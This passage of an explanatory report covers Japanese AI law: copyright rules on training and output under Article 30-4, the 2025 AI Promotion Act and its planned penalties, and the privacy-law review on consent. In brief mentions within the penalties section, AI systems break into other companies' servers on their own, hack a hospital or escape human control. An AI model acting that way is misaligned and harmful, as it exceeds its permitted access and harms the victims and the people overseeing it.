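The rule is harder to apply when a developer trains on a few works and, without intending to reproduce them, gets output that strongly reflects them. The subcommittee left such situations to be decided case by case, on the facts. The test is whether the developer aimed for output in which a person could directly perceive the works' creative expression.

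Some specialists reject the idea of coexisting purposes. They argue that data analysis never has an enjoyment purpose, because the statute gives it as an example of a use without one. Ueno cites the scholar Yasuyuki Echi and a statement by Makiko Takabe at a meeting of the copyright subdivision on 19 March 2024. The wording of Article 30-4 supports their view. It covers the listed cases "or any other case" without an enjoyment purpose, which suggests that the listed cases qualify automatically. Ueno replies that Article 47-5 also deals with data analysis and lets an operator show small extracts under certain conditions. It therefore makes sense to apply Article 47-5 instead when a developer plans to output the original works. Otherwise a developer could prepare such output without meeting that article's conditions.

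A developer's purpose is difficult to prove, so the subcommittee considered whether a model's output could serve as evidence of it. Occasional near-copies do not normally prove that the developer wanted them. If near-copies are remarkably frequent, a court may treat this as one sign of an enjoyment purpose, but not as proof. The December draft did not include the word "remarkably". Ueno had it added after warning that businesses might think they would lose the exception unless they prevented "frequent" near-copies. The subcommittee set no percentage. Near-copies that users deliberately extract do not count against the developer.

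### Systems that search and summarise

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and passes them to the model, which writes an answer from them. To make the collection searchable, the operator typically converts the texts into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content. This involves copying the texts, so the operator needs a copyright exception or permission even if it trains no model.

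Under the General Understanding, Article 30-4 can cover this copying if the operator does not aim to output the documents' creative expression. An operator with that aim must either get permission or rely on Article 47-5 and show only minor extracts.

For example, a service that answers questions about restaurants from a publisher's reviews can report that three critics found the noodles too salty, because copyright does not protect that information. A short quotation beside a link to the review may be lawful under Article 47-5. The service needs a licence if it gives users most of a review or if its main purpose is to supply the reviews themselves.

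This division is clear in principle but hard for operators to apply, because they have to copy the documents before anyone asks a question, and the output may then quote a document where they expected a paraphrase. Ueno expects the scope of Article 47-5 to become a major issue in Japan as such services spread.

### Imitating one creator's style

Suppose a developer trains a model on every picture by one illustrator, and customers use it to make thousands of new pictures in the same style. None of the new pictures copies a particular original, but the illustrator's clients stop commissioning work. The illustrator might argue that the training falls within Article 30-4's proviso because it unreasonably prejudices the illustrator's interests.

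Most of the subcommittee rejected this argument. They accepted that AI output could take demand away from a particular creator. But a style is an idea, and in their view the proviso does not cover business lost to pictures that share only ideas with the creator's work.

"A certain number" of members disagreed. They thought the owner's "interests" in the proviso need not be the same as the losses that infringement causes, so demand lost to AI output could count as harm to those interests. The members argued intensely over this passage and rewrote it several times. According to Ueno, it is the only place where the subcommittee recorded a minority opinion in the main text instead of a footnote. Some scholars outside the subcommittee also argue that training aimed at one creator could damage the future market for that creator's works.

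Ueno has three objections to the minority view:

- Imitating a style harms no interest that copyright protects, so it can hardly be "unreasonable" prejudice to a copyright owner.
- Everyone agrees that Article 30-4 allows reverse engineering. A programmer may take a rival's software apart, learn its unprotected algorithms and write a competing program. It would be strange if the rival's lost sales then made the analysis unlawful.
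- The minority's reading could discourage developers from building specialised models that are meant to produce a lot of output.

The comparison with reverse engineering is the strongest of these arguments, because the minority would have to explain why programmers must tolerate a kind of competition that illustrators need not. The argument about protected interests is less persuasive because it comes close to assuming an answer to the point in dispute, which is whether the proviso may protect more than the law of infringement does. The minority's reading might discourage some specialised models, but many creators want that result.

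The illustrator may still have a claim under the majority's view. A small set of one person's pictures may share creative expression as well as a style, for example if the same character appears in all of them. If a developer fine-tunes a model to output that expression, the training also has an enjoyment purpose, so Article 30-4 does not apply. Any output that reproduces the expression may also infringe copyright.

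The subcommittee added that someone who floods the market with imitations could be liable under general tort law for harming another person's business or personal interests. Such a claim would probably be hard to win. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that using works outside the Copyright Act's protection is not a tort unless it harms a separate, legally protected interest, and a court might reason similarly about styles.

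### Databases, paid access and blocked crawlers

Everyone in the subcommittee agreed that the proviso applies when a developer copies a database that its owner sells for computer analysis, but members disagreed about how this applies to ordinary websites.

A newspaper might let people read its articles on its website and charge developers for an API (application programming interface), a channel through which a program can request data, that supplies the articles as a database ready for analysis. A developer might skip the API and use a crawler to collect the articles from the website. The subcommittee said this may fall within the proviso if the crawler takes enough to reproduce some of the database's own creative expression.

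Another scenario involves a newspaper that does not yet sell such a database. The newspaper cannot exclude its articles from Article 30-4 merely by objecting to AI training. But if its website blocks AI crawlers and it has compiled or licensed similar databases before, a court might infer that it plans to sell one containing the website's articles. A developer that bypasses the block and collects articles in bulk would then damage a future market, and the exception might not apply. The newspaper need not block every AI crawler, since blocking several of the main ones can help to show its plans. Some members disagreed, thinking that bypassing a block would not necessarily harm the database's market, or that the proviso should not apply even if it did.

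In both scenarios, the developer infringes copyright in the database but not in the individual articles. Ueno insisted on this point, and the subcommittee added the words "in relation to the relevant database work" at the very end of the drafting. A freelance reporter who kept the copyright in one article therefore has no claim under this rule, even if the newspaper wins.

The newspaper would also have to show that its database is organised for analysis and is creative in how its contents were selected or arranged, which is what copyright in a database protects. It must then show that the crawler took enough to reproduce the creative part. For Ueno, this means the copied material must match the editors' choice of which events to cover. An ordinary article archive does not qualify merely because its owner licenses it for analysis. If the newspaper can meet these conditions, Ueno thinks it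 could ask a court to stop the collection before the crawler has finished.

The subcommittee did not settle whether the proviso applies beyond databases of this kind. Ueno thinks it generally covers only such databases when the 2009 exception already allowed the copying, because the Diet meant the 2018 reform to expand that exception, but Echi disagrees.

### Pirated copies, payment and finished models

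The subcommittee did not exclude pirated copies from Article 30-4. It reasoned that often only the copyright owner can tell whether a copy is unlawful, and that "pirated" could describe anything from a site full of unlawfully copied manga to a social media post that quotes too much. But it said developers should strictly avoid collecting data from sites they know are pirate sites. A developer that knowingly collects data from such sites is more likely to be liable if its model later produces infringing output. One opinion in a footnote went further and suggested that knowingly using pirated copies makes the proviso more likely to apply.

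The subcommittee thought a statutory scheme to compensate creators would be hard to justify, because training does not normally harm the interests that copyright protects. This reasoning follows from the premise of the 2018 reform, which creators were disputing. The subcommittee left open whether the market could provide other ways to pay them.

If training infringed copyright, the owner may be able to have the work removed from a dataset that the developer is likely to use again. Courts would not normally order the developer to destroy the model, because a model can usually produce output that doesn't resemble any of the works it was trained on. They might order this if the model is highly likely to produce near-copies, in which case the model itself could count as a copy. Removing a single work's influence from a finished model is usually unrealistic, because the developer might have to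 retrain the model from scratch.

### When output infringes

The General Understanding applies the usual test of similarity and dependence to AI output. Similarity is assessed the same way as for human work. Dependence is more complicated, because a model trained on a picture may produce a near-copy for a user who has never seen the original.

A government committee had already discussed this problem in a March 2017 report, which Ueno quotes. If courts always denied dependence in such cases, people could use AI to copy works without liability. If a work's presence in the training data were always enough to establish dependence, people would effectively lose the defence of independent creation. The subcommittee chose a presumption that the user can sometimes rebut.

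| Did the user know the work? | Was it in the training data? | Result if the output is similar |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either way | The output depends on the work and can infringe |
| No | Yes | Courts normally presume dependence |
| No | No | The similarity is a coincidence and does not infringe |

A copyright owner can show that the user knew the work by proving, for example, that the user uploaded it to the system or typed its title. A court may also infer that the user knew the work if it was easily accessible or if the output is extremely similar to it. The owner therefore does not always have to find out what was in the training data, though a court can sometimes order the developer to disclose this.

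Even when the work was in the training data, a court might find no dependence if the user can show that the system has safeguards, such as an output filter, that prevent it from reproducing the works it was trained on. This defence seems narrow, because an owner will not sue until the system has produced a similar picture despite the safeguards. One opinion in the subcommittee was that filters should affect only whether the user was negligent.

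A user who infringes innocently owes no damages and faces no criminal penalty, but may still have to pay the owner roughly what a licence would have cost, because the law does not let people keep an unjustified gain. People may generate a near-copy at home for their own use, but this permission does not cover posting it online.

Developers and service providers can be liable as well as users. According to Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, this is more likely if the system produces infringing output very often, or if the company knows that the system tends to produce near-copies and does nothing to prevent them.

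### The July 2024 checklist

The General Understanding is 45 pages long and has many opinions in its footnotes. On 31 July 2024 the agency published a checklist and guidance that turned the document into advice for developers, service providers, business users, private users and copyright owners. The agency warned that anyone who ignores an item on the checklist is not automatically liable, and that anyone who follows every item may still be.

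The agency recommends that developers keep records of where their training data came from and why they chose a particular method, since whoever relies on an exception must normally prove that its conditions are met. It also recommends measures to stop a model from producing near-copies, partly because they help to show that the developer had no enjoyment purpose. The General Understanding had included this only as an opinion in a footnote.

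The agency advises copyright owners to block crawlers through robots.txt or put their works behind a login. It also suggests that they sell their works as a database for AI training, and says this lets them legally prevent others from training on the works without permission.

Ueno complains that this last suggestion may mislead people, because under the General Understanding the owner would gain a claim based on the database, not on the individual works. For example, a photographer might offer 500 pictures as a training dataset and also display them on a website. If a crawler took forty of them, the photographer could not object on the basis of copyright in those photographs, and would have to show that the dataset involved a creative selection or arrangement and that the crawler reproduced it. This would be especially hard if the dataset contained everything the photographer had ever taken.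 The complaint is justified, and individual creators who cannot afford a lawyer are the most likely to be misled.

The subcommittee had also hoped that the two sides would agree on rules of their own. The agency and the economy ministry later set up a network for discussion. In May 2025 its members included associations of newspapers, manga artists and actors, as well as Google and several Japanese AI companies.

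### Whether the subcommittee narrowed the 2018 law

According to SOFTIC, the agency held that the General Understanding only refined the interpretation of existing law. Industry mostly agreed. JEITA, the electronics association, understood the draft to keep the current legal framework but asked for clarification on some points. JANE (2024), an association of technology businesses, praised the draft for building on the basic idea of Article 30-4 and expected it to make collecting data easier.

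Two official documents provide good evidence for this view. The agency's 2019 guidance had already excluded from the exception any use that had enjoyment of the work as a secondary purpose. An earlier summary from the Cabinet Office (内閣府) applied the same rule to AI. Its example was a developer that extracts information from landscape photographs to make a 3D film in which viewers could recognise the photographs' essential features. The summary also excluded databases sold for analysis.

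Others thought that the law had become less generous, a possibility WIPR raised in the title of *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise*. If Echi is right that data analysis never has an enjoyment purpose, the subcommittee narrowed the exception without asking the Diet. The comment on Meiji University's website cited the passage on technical blocks as an example of going too far. Murakami (2024), writing for the Japan Intellectual Property Association in *Our Thoughts on Training Data and Copyright*, argued instead that Japan's law had never been so different from other countries' laws, or such a "paradise".

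The General Understanding mostly spelled out the 2018 law. It went beyond that law most clearly in its passage on databases that nobody is selling yet. The 2009 exception excluded only databases compiled for analysis, so a developer that copied articles from a website before any such database existed would probably have been within the law. Under the subcommittee's reading, the same developer might infringe copyright because the publisher seems likely to sell such a database later. The agency's 2019 test had already mentioned potential future markets, but the subcommittee took the idea further than the Diet had clearly authorised. The exception remained about as broad as before for ordinary training on large collections of public web pages.

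## The AI Promotion Act of 2025 and the plan to add penalties

While the copyright subcommittee was interpreting Article 30-4, other officials were studying whether Japan needed a law specifically about AI. They first considered binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Instead, in May 2025, the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, which contained no penalties. In November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill to add binding duties.

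### Why the government chose a light law

In early 2024, general laws such as the Penal Code and the APPI applied to AI in Japan, and businesses had voluntary guidelines, but no binding rules targeted large or high-risk models. In *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* ("On the Approach to AI Regulation"), the government's AI Strategy Team (2024) preferred to rely on guidelines where possible, because legislation lags behind the technology and detailed rules can obstruct innovation.

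The team thought the government should avoid regulating low-risk developers, many of them start-ups and researchers, but it made an exception for high-risk developers. It suggested considering a law requiring developers of large general-purpose models to set up risk management and disclose information, as the European Union and the United States were starting to do. A body run jointly by government and industry could write the details. The team also recorded calls for the state to order improvements and publish company names when AI was likely to be misused.

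A study group (AI制度研究会) under the AI Strategy Council, the government's expert panel on AI, took up the question that summer. The group and the council's joint report of February 2025, *中間とりまとめ* ("Interim Summary"), compared penalties with guidelines. Penalties let the authorities force companies to comply, but they can hold back an industry, and legislators need time to define exactly what they forbid. The experts also believed that Japanese companies are so careful to obey the law that penalties might make them hesitate to develop new services. Guidelines are quicker to change but depend on companies' willingness to follow them.

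The experts thought a statute without penalties could still influence companies, including foreign ones, by stating their duties. They recommended binding regulation only where voluntary efforts could not be expected to work, and wanted ministries to use existing laws first. A table in the report listed types of AI risk alongside the existing laws that covered them. Training on personal data without consent came under the APPI, and training a model to imitate particular manga characters came under the Copyright Act. The only risk listed without a law was that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a human.

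The experts did want a statute to help the government get information. The government could not study the risks without help from the foreign companies that supplied most of the generative AI used in Japan. When the council adopted the draft report on 26 December 2024, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba asked for a bill soon (Jiji Press, 2024, *AI事業者協力へ法整備*).

The public had until 23 January to comment on the experts' draft report, and the panel's secretariat counted 4,557 comments, 340 of them from 38 organisations. But by 20 January the government had decided to leave penalties and improvement orders out of the bill, as Jiji Press reported in *悪質事業者名を公表* (2025). Instead, it planned to investigate serious abuses and publish the names of those responsible. Although the consultation was about the report and not the bill, the timing suggests that the comments had little influence on the decision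 about penalties.

The Cabinet Office's summary of the bill justified promoting AI by showing that Japan lagged in investment and use. Japan ranked twelfth in private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion against America's $67.2 billion, and only 9% of individuals used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States. The summary also cited survey results that could just as easily have supported a stricter law. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation.

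### What the Act contains

The Cabinet approved the bill and submitted it to the Diet on 28 February 2025, according to the lawyer Fukuoka (2025) in *AI新法を読み解く* ("Understanding the New AI Law"). The Diet passed it on 28 May. It was promulgated on 4 June as Act No. 53 of 2025, and most of it took effect that day. The rest, including the provisions on a new AI Strategy Headquarters, took effect on 1 September. Both houses adopted supplementary resolutions on the bill, which the Cabinet Office publishes.

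The Act has 28 articles in four chapters. Its purpose, in the English outline from Japanese Law Translation, is "improving people's lives, and developing the national economy". An early government summary of the bill defined AI-related technology broadly, as technology that artificially replaces human cognition, reasoning and judgement, together with the information systems that use it. The summary listed four principles:

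- Japan should keep its own ability to develop AI and make its AI industry more competitive.
- Policy should cover every stage from basic research to everyday use.
- Research and use should be transparent and appropriate.
- Japan should cooperate with other countries and take a leading role.

The Prime Minister chairs the AI Strategy Headquarters, and every Cabinet minister is a member. The headquarters can ask other government bodies to cooperate. The Act requires the government to write an AI Basic Plan that describes the policies it will carry out.

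The Cabinet Office's summary of the enacted law lists responsibilities for the state, local governments, research institutions, businesses and the public. Most of the detailed responsibilities fall on the state, which must support research, train people, take part in making international rules and prepare guidelines. In *日本のAI法制* ("Japan's AI Legislation"), One Asia Lawyers Group (2026) finds that only Article 7 is really addressed to companies. Under that article, businesses that use AI must cooperate with national and local government policy, but they face no penalty if they refuse.

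The government adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025 under Article 13. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) notes that the guidelines do not define "appropriateness" or set mandatory standards, and leave each organisation to choose measures that suit its circumstances. One Asia Lawyers still advises companies not to conclude that they can ignore the system. In practice, the guidelines and the older AI Guidelines for Business show companies what conduct the government expects.

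### How far it is a data law

The AI Promotion Act does not change any rule on copying works or using personal data. The AI Strategy Council intended this. In its report, the council left copyright to the ministries already working on it and said that existing laws should remain the main way to deal with both copyright and personal information.

The Act affects data mainly through public investment. It directs the state to develop facilities and other resources for AI research and to encourage organisations to share them. The reason, according to the council's report, is that developers need large amounts of training data and large computing facilities, which start-ups may be unable to afford. The government was already preparing high-quality Japanese-language data and supplying it to companies.

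Suppose a start-up wants to train a diagnostic model on patient records from ten hospitals. The Act supports policies that might give the start-up cheaper computing power or a public collection of medical texts, but the APPI still determines whether the hospitals can share the records.

The Act's principle of transparency might have led to a duty to disclose training data. In its report, the council described the European Union's disclosure rules for general-purpose models and a California law on the data used to train AI. For Japan, it made a much weaker recommendation, that the government consider supporting "appropriate transparency" of datasets in its guidelines. It also wanted companies to share only information that was truly necessary, because research often involves trade secrets.

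In its outline of the guidelines, the Cabinet Office asked developers and businesses to be transparent and show consideration for the people affected, given how much AI innovation depends on data. These people could include authors and patients whose works and records are used as data, but the outline gives them no enforceable rights. A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her books cannot use the Act to find out. The government later dealt with disclosure to copyright owners in a separate voluntary code.

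### Data in the AI Basic Plan

The government drew up the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. That month, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gave the headquarters seven priorities, according to the company Timewell. One was a data strategy covering training data and shared platforms, for which Timewell reports no numerical target. Others included developing advanced Japanese models, giving more than 100,000 public servants access to generative AI from May 2026, and expanding the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates model safety, towards 200 staff.

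Most of Japan's draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 was for building models. White & Case, in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, puts the total at ¥502.7 billion, of which ¥455.9 billion was for strengthening Japan's ability to develop AI. This included more than ¥387.3 billion, over three-quarters of the whole budget, for a multimodal foundation model, a general-purpose model that handles several kinds of material, such as text and images. Building it takes a great deal of data, so the budget may do more for Japanese datasets than the Act's wording does.

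The government started revising the plan after about six months. Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* attributes the revision to the rapid progress of AI, particularly the risk of cyberattacks using advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. On 23 June 2026, JANE, the association of technology businesses, complained that the public had less than a week to comment on the draft and asked for about a month. It said the government had handled the guidelines similarly. The law's supporters value quick revision, but here it left outsiders little time to respond.

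The Cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July 2026. According to Cabinet Office slides from that month, officials hoped to get more data by first using AI in workplaces, including in robots and industry-specific tools, and then organising the data this produced. A factory that installs AI-controlled machines, for example, would collect records of their performance that developers could use to improve the next version. This approach suits Japan's large manufacturing sector and avoids some of the disputes over material from the web. But many workplaces also hold records about employees, customers or patients, and the plan cannot override the APPI. The government was reforming those rules separately, under a June 2025 policy on data use.

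According to One Asia Lawyers, the second plan also promised an active and constant review of AI-related rules, including the AI Promotion Act itself.

### How the investigation power worked

Under Article 16, the state collects information about how people develop and use AI, and analyses cases where improper development or use has harmed people's rights or interests. It can then give businesses guidance, advice and information, and take "other necessary measures".

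Clifford Chance, in *Japan's inaugural AI regulations* (2025), objected that the bill's abstract language left the extent of the government's authority unclear. "Necessary measures" could cover many things. According to press reports, they were expected to include publishing offenders' names, which could damage a company's reputation even without a fine.

The government has used the power at least once. A working group that it set up to review the law recorded in November 2026 that some businesses had not cooperated with an investigation under Article 16. 日本時事新聞, in *AI法見直しの骨子案* ("Outline for Revising the AI Act", 2026), points out that the group did not identify the businesses or the investigation.

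This evidence is limited, because the number of businesses that refused and their reasons are unknown. Some may have been protecting trade secrets. But it weakens the council's 2025 argument that a statute could influence companies just by stating their duties, since some businesses did not cooperate even though Article 7 already gave them a duty to do so.

The working group's members raised other problems at their first meeting on 28 October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) ("AI Act Review") reports that one member thought voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another questioned whether officials could ask for reports when harm was only likely, since Article 16 refers to harm that has already occurred. If they could not, that would be a serious limit in dealing with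 a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### The November 2026 outline

George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired the seven-member working group, which included academics, lawyers and the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA. At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials proposed binding rules only for AI above a certain level of performance, and only for particular risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else. The plan was close to the AI Strategy Team's proposal of May 2024.

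The group's outline of 18 November limited the new rules to the risk that someone uses AI for a cyberattack or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and the risk that AI behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. The group rejected general regulation of AI development and use, and kept the aim of making Japan more competitive.

On 27 November the AI strategy panel outlined a bill. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) says the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. Citing the Kyodo news agency, *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), from the technology site IT之家, adds that providers would have to make their models refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. They would also have to prevent the models from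 breaking into other companies' servers on their own.

| | Act in force | November 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on companies | Cooperate with government policy | Providers of high-performance AI must take safety measures |
| Information | The state asks companies to cooperate | Companies must report serious incidents and answer official requests |
| Government response | Guidance, advice and other necessary measures | Recommendations, then binding orders |
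| Penalties | None | For failing to report or disobeying an order |
| Rules on copying works or using personal data | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The rules would cover a provider if its AI was capable enough to play a central part in serious harm and had a certain number of users in Japan. The working group thought foreign providers should "naturally" be included. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. People who only use AI would face no penalty. The group was reluctant to impose the same duties on a company that builds another firm's model into its own product if the original provider had already made the model safe. It considered leaving out specialised services whose design makes them low-risk.

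The group did not set a performance threshold. Officials compared foreign rules that set thresholds by the amount of computation used in training. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, while the rules in California and some other American states start at 10²⁶. One member argued that computation would become a less useful measure as developers learned to train powerful models with less of it, and wanted tests of what a model can do.

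The penalties would be indirect. Suppose a company's chatbot breaks into a hospital's computers because its safeguards are poor. The company must report the incident and could be punished for failing to do so, but the amended Act would not punish it for the poor safeguards themselves. The government would first recommend improvements. If the company ignored the recommendation, the government could order the improvements, and disobeying that order would bring a penalty.

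*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports maximum penalties of a ¥100 million fine (about $628,000) for businesses and a year in prison for individuals. It also reports that officials could inspect companies and publish the names of those that defy them. These figures are less certain than the proposal's main features because they come from a secondary account and the working group's outline specified no amounts. If they are right, the fine would be small by European standards. The European Union can fine a provider of such models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion.

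The government intended to publish its overall reform plan by the end of 2026, according to another IT之家 report (2026), *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施*. As of early December 2026, the bill remains an outline, but Faisal expects it to reach the Diet in the 2027 ordinary session, which usually opens in January.

### What companies and politicians wanted

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI Japan. They disagreed mostly about how far the rules should go.

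Anthropic Japan said voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. It suggested reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months, but wanted other countries to accept the same reports and safety tests. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed requirements that companies would have to meet before releasing a model. It wanted incident reports limited to events such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan, and consistent with existing rules on reporting cyber incidents.

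SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer in the SoftBank group, worried about having to hand over trade secrets. It also argued that if the rules did not reach foreign companies, domestic ones would bear an unfair share of the burden. This concern is reasonable because a Japanese company has offices and managers in Japan that officials can reach, while a foreign provider may have neither there. The outline accepted the principle that the law should cover foreign services, but including them does not ensure that Japan can enforce an order against them.

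The outline included many of the companies' requests, such as protection for trade secrets, consistency with foreign rules and less duplicate reporting. Some members of the working group had raised tougher options, such as emergency orders and direct punishment where public safety was at stake. The indirect penalties favored in the outline make it easier for companies to correct mistakes, but recommendations and orders may be too slow to stop a cyberattack already under way. The group still had to decide how to deal with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, when nobody knows who developed them.

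Creators would gain little from the proposals. In April 2026, a panel of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to consider adding penalties to the AI law because of deepfakes and copyright infringement (Asia Today, *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy*). The working group left such problems to existing laws.

### Whether starting with a light law was a mistake

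The strategy did let the government act quickly. The Diet passed the Act less than four months after the council's final report, and the government revised the Basic Plan within eight months of writing it. A stricter law would have taken longer to draft, and any threshold based on computing power might soon have needed changing. Waiting also gave officials a clearer idea of which risks needed binding rules, so the 2026 proposals affect far fewer companies than a general AI law would.

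The government knew about the main risks before it dropped penalties. The AI Strategy Team mentioned cyberattacks and AI escaping human control in May 2024, and the council's report discussed attacks using chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Under the light law, officials can revise guidelines in a few months, but they need a new act before they can force a company to answer questions. If the Diet passes the bill in 2027, the new duties will come roughly two years or more after the original Act.

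A light law was a sensible choice for most businesses, because they pose little danger and unclear rules might have led them to delay useful products. It is harder to justify for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The council had said that officials could not understand the risks without information from these companies. A compulsory duty to report serious incidents would have placed no burden on most of the industry, and would have given the government a way to respond when some businesses refused to cooperate.

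## The review of the privacy law, 2023 to January 2026

In June 2023 the PPC, Japan's privacy regulator, warned OpenAI not to gather sensitive personal information without consent when collecting data to train ChatGPT. In January 2026 the PPC proposed letting AI developers gather sensitive information from public websites, and receive unpublished records from other organisations, without consent. The proposal followed a long review of the APPI, Japan's privacy law, during which the PPC changed its view of the purpose of consent.

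### The warning to OpenAI

The PPC sent the warning on 1 June 2023 and published it the next day. Italy's regulator had already suspended ChatGPT temporarily. The Japanese action was much gentler, and MLex's *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny* called it "only a slap on the hand". The PPC issued the warning under Article 147 of the APPI, which allows it to give businesses guidance and advice, as Atsumi & Sakai's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023) describes. The PPC imposed no fine but said it might take further action if new concerns came up.

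In the warning, the PPC told OpenAI not to acquire sensitive information about users or anyone else without prior consent, unless one of the APPI's exceptions applied. It made four demands about collecting training data:

- OpenAI should take the necessary steps to keep sensitive information out of the material it collects.
- As soon as possible after collection, it should reduce whatever sensitive information the material may still contain.
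- If it then discovers more, it should delete the information or make the person unidentifiable, and do so before turning the material into a training dataset.
- If the person concerned or the PPC asks it not to collect sensitive information from a particular site or third party, it should comply unless it has a legitimate reason to refuse.

The PPC also asked OpenAI not to handle sensitive information typed in by users who had opted out of training, and to explain in Japanese what it used personal information for. In the same notice, the PPC warned Japanese businesses that they may break the law by typing customers' data into a chatbot if the provider uses the data for anything except producing the answer.

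The PPC's four demands of OpenAI were easier to meet than the APPI itself. The APPI bars a company from saving a forum post about a neighbour's criminal record without the neighbour's consent, whereas the demands only required OpenAI to try not to save such a post, and to remove it before training if it was collected anyway. In practice, the PPC already accepted that crawlers would pick up some information the law barred them from collecting, but it left the consent rule unchanged.

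### The interim summary of June 2024

The PPC began its periodic review on 15 November 2023. It started hearing from business and other organisations in late November, listed its topics in February 2024 and started consulting experts in April. On 27 June it published an interim summary, and at that point it hoped to amend the law in 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *個人情報保護委員会：3年ごと見直しの中間整理を発表* (2024).

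The PPC considered new exceptions to consent but did not yet plan to allow AI training without consent. It judged the exceptions as the existing law does, by whether a use benefits society or serves the public interest. A hospital studying an epidemic easily passes that test, but a company building a commercial chatbot might not.

The interim summary also raised two ways to enforce the law against businesses. One was a surcharge, which is an administrative fine. The other was collective lawsuits, in which approved consumer organisations could ask a court to stop a violation or could recover compensation for its victims. Kuroda and colleagues explain that the PPC thought both would affect businesses and individuals so much that it needed more agreement first. It referred them to a panel of experts.

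The public had a month to comment. The PPC received 2,448 comments from 1,731 people and organisations, all but 72 of them individuals. By the PPC's count, 1,486 of the comments concerned generative AI and 52 concerned the surcharge. The count doesn't separate support from opposition, so we can tell that people cared about AI training but not what they wanted.

JANE urged the PPC not to hurry. It pointed out that a review every three years need not lead to a new law each time, and it wanted a careful study of the effects before the PPC tightened any rule.

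### Fines and collective lawsuits

The expert panel met seven times between July and December 2024 and published its report on 25 December. It identified four types of violation that could lead to a surcharge. It also discussed limiting the surcharge to large cases in which a business had taken too little care and had infringed people's rights. The panel recorded the arguments for and against a surcharge but did not settle whether Japan should have one, and opponents later used this effectively in their arguments.

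Supporters of a surcharge argued that breaking the law could be profitable. If a business sold personal data illegally and stopped when the PPC ordered it to, it could keep the money. One person who commented in 2025 described a similar problem in consumer sales law, where an offender had paid a ¥3 million fine and kept several billion yen in improper profits.

Business opponents answered that a surcharge would deter companies from using data lawfully. They also complained that the panel had never agreed on which "malicious" cases it meant. If the problem was brokers who sell lists of names to criminals, they said, the PPC should look for a way to target those brokers. Supporters replied that American regulators can impose civil penalties for privacy violations and that American companies use data more than anyone. This is a fair answer to the claim that penalties stop companies from using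 data, though it doesn't rule out harm from a badly drafted penalty.

Supporters of collective lawsuits argued that victims of a data leak typically each lose too little to make suing alone worthwhile. Opponents said that a consumer group can recognise an unfair contract term by reading it, but can't tell from outside whether a company has mishandled data, so it might accuse the wrong company.

新保, in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和7年改正に向けた考察*, says that business opposition to the surcharge was one reason the review took so many twists and turns.

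### Why consent came to seem unnecessary

An argument made in a second, broader discussion changed the policy on consent. Business groups had responded to the interim summary by asking the PPC to reconsider the law from first principles. On 16 October 2024 the PPC published a list of basic questions, and in November and December its staff put them to 11 experts and 17 organisations. One of the experts was George Shishido, who later chaired the working group on the AI law.

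The staff asked what a person's consent is supposed to achieve. Their summary of the hearings describes two main answers:

- Consent is a way of keeping businesses in check. People learn what a company plans to do with their data and can refuse if it might hurt them.
- Consent is a right in itself. People are entitled to decide what happens to information about them, whether or not it could hurt them.

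On the first view, consent matters little when an analysis produces only general results. Suppose a developer studies the records of 100,000 patients and finds that a certain pattern of blood test results often precedes kidney failure. The finding describes patients in general and would be almost the same if any one of them had refused. No patient gets a worse loan or an unwanted sales call because of it. By contrast, a customer has a strong reason to want a say when a lender uses their medical history to set their interest rate.

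Most interviewees extended this reasoning to generative AI. They assumed that training turns personal data into parameters that contain no personal information, and concluded that the people described in the data did not need to be involved. Those who saw consent as a right in itself disagreed, and some wanted people to have a say over training on their information.

AI specialists added that if a few people refused, the finished model would hardly change, but finding everything about those people in the training data would be extremely difficult. They thought it more realistic to control the model's output. Their first claim also helps the case for letting people refuse. If refusals barely affect a model, developers can't object that refusals would ruin it, and their real complaint is the difficulty of searching the training data.

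The argument is convincing for the kidney study. It is weaker for a language model trained on web pages full of names, because such a model may repeat what it learned about a particular person. Some commenters who wanted the exception acknowledged to the PPC that it is hard to remove personal information from a model completely, and feared losing the exception if even a trace remained. The kidney finding also carries a risk. It identifies nobody, but the developer may have received 100,000 named records to produce it, and someone could leak or misuse those records.

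Ochiai (2026) notes in *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research* that people sometimes describe the resulting exception as the personal-data counterpart of Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act. The reasoning is similar, since officials held in 2018 that a copy does not harm an author if nobody enjoys the work, and the PPC held in 2025 that an analysis does little harm to a person if it singles nobody out. Both arguments are weaker when a model reproduces its training material.

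### The proposals of early 2025

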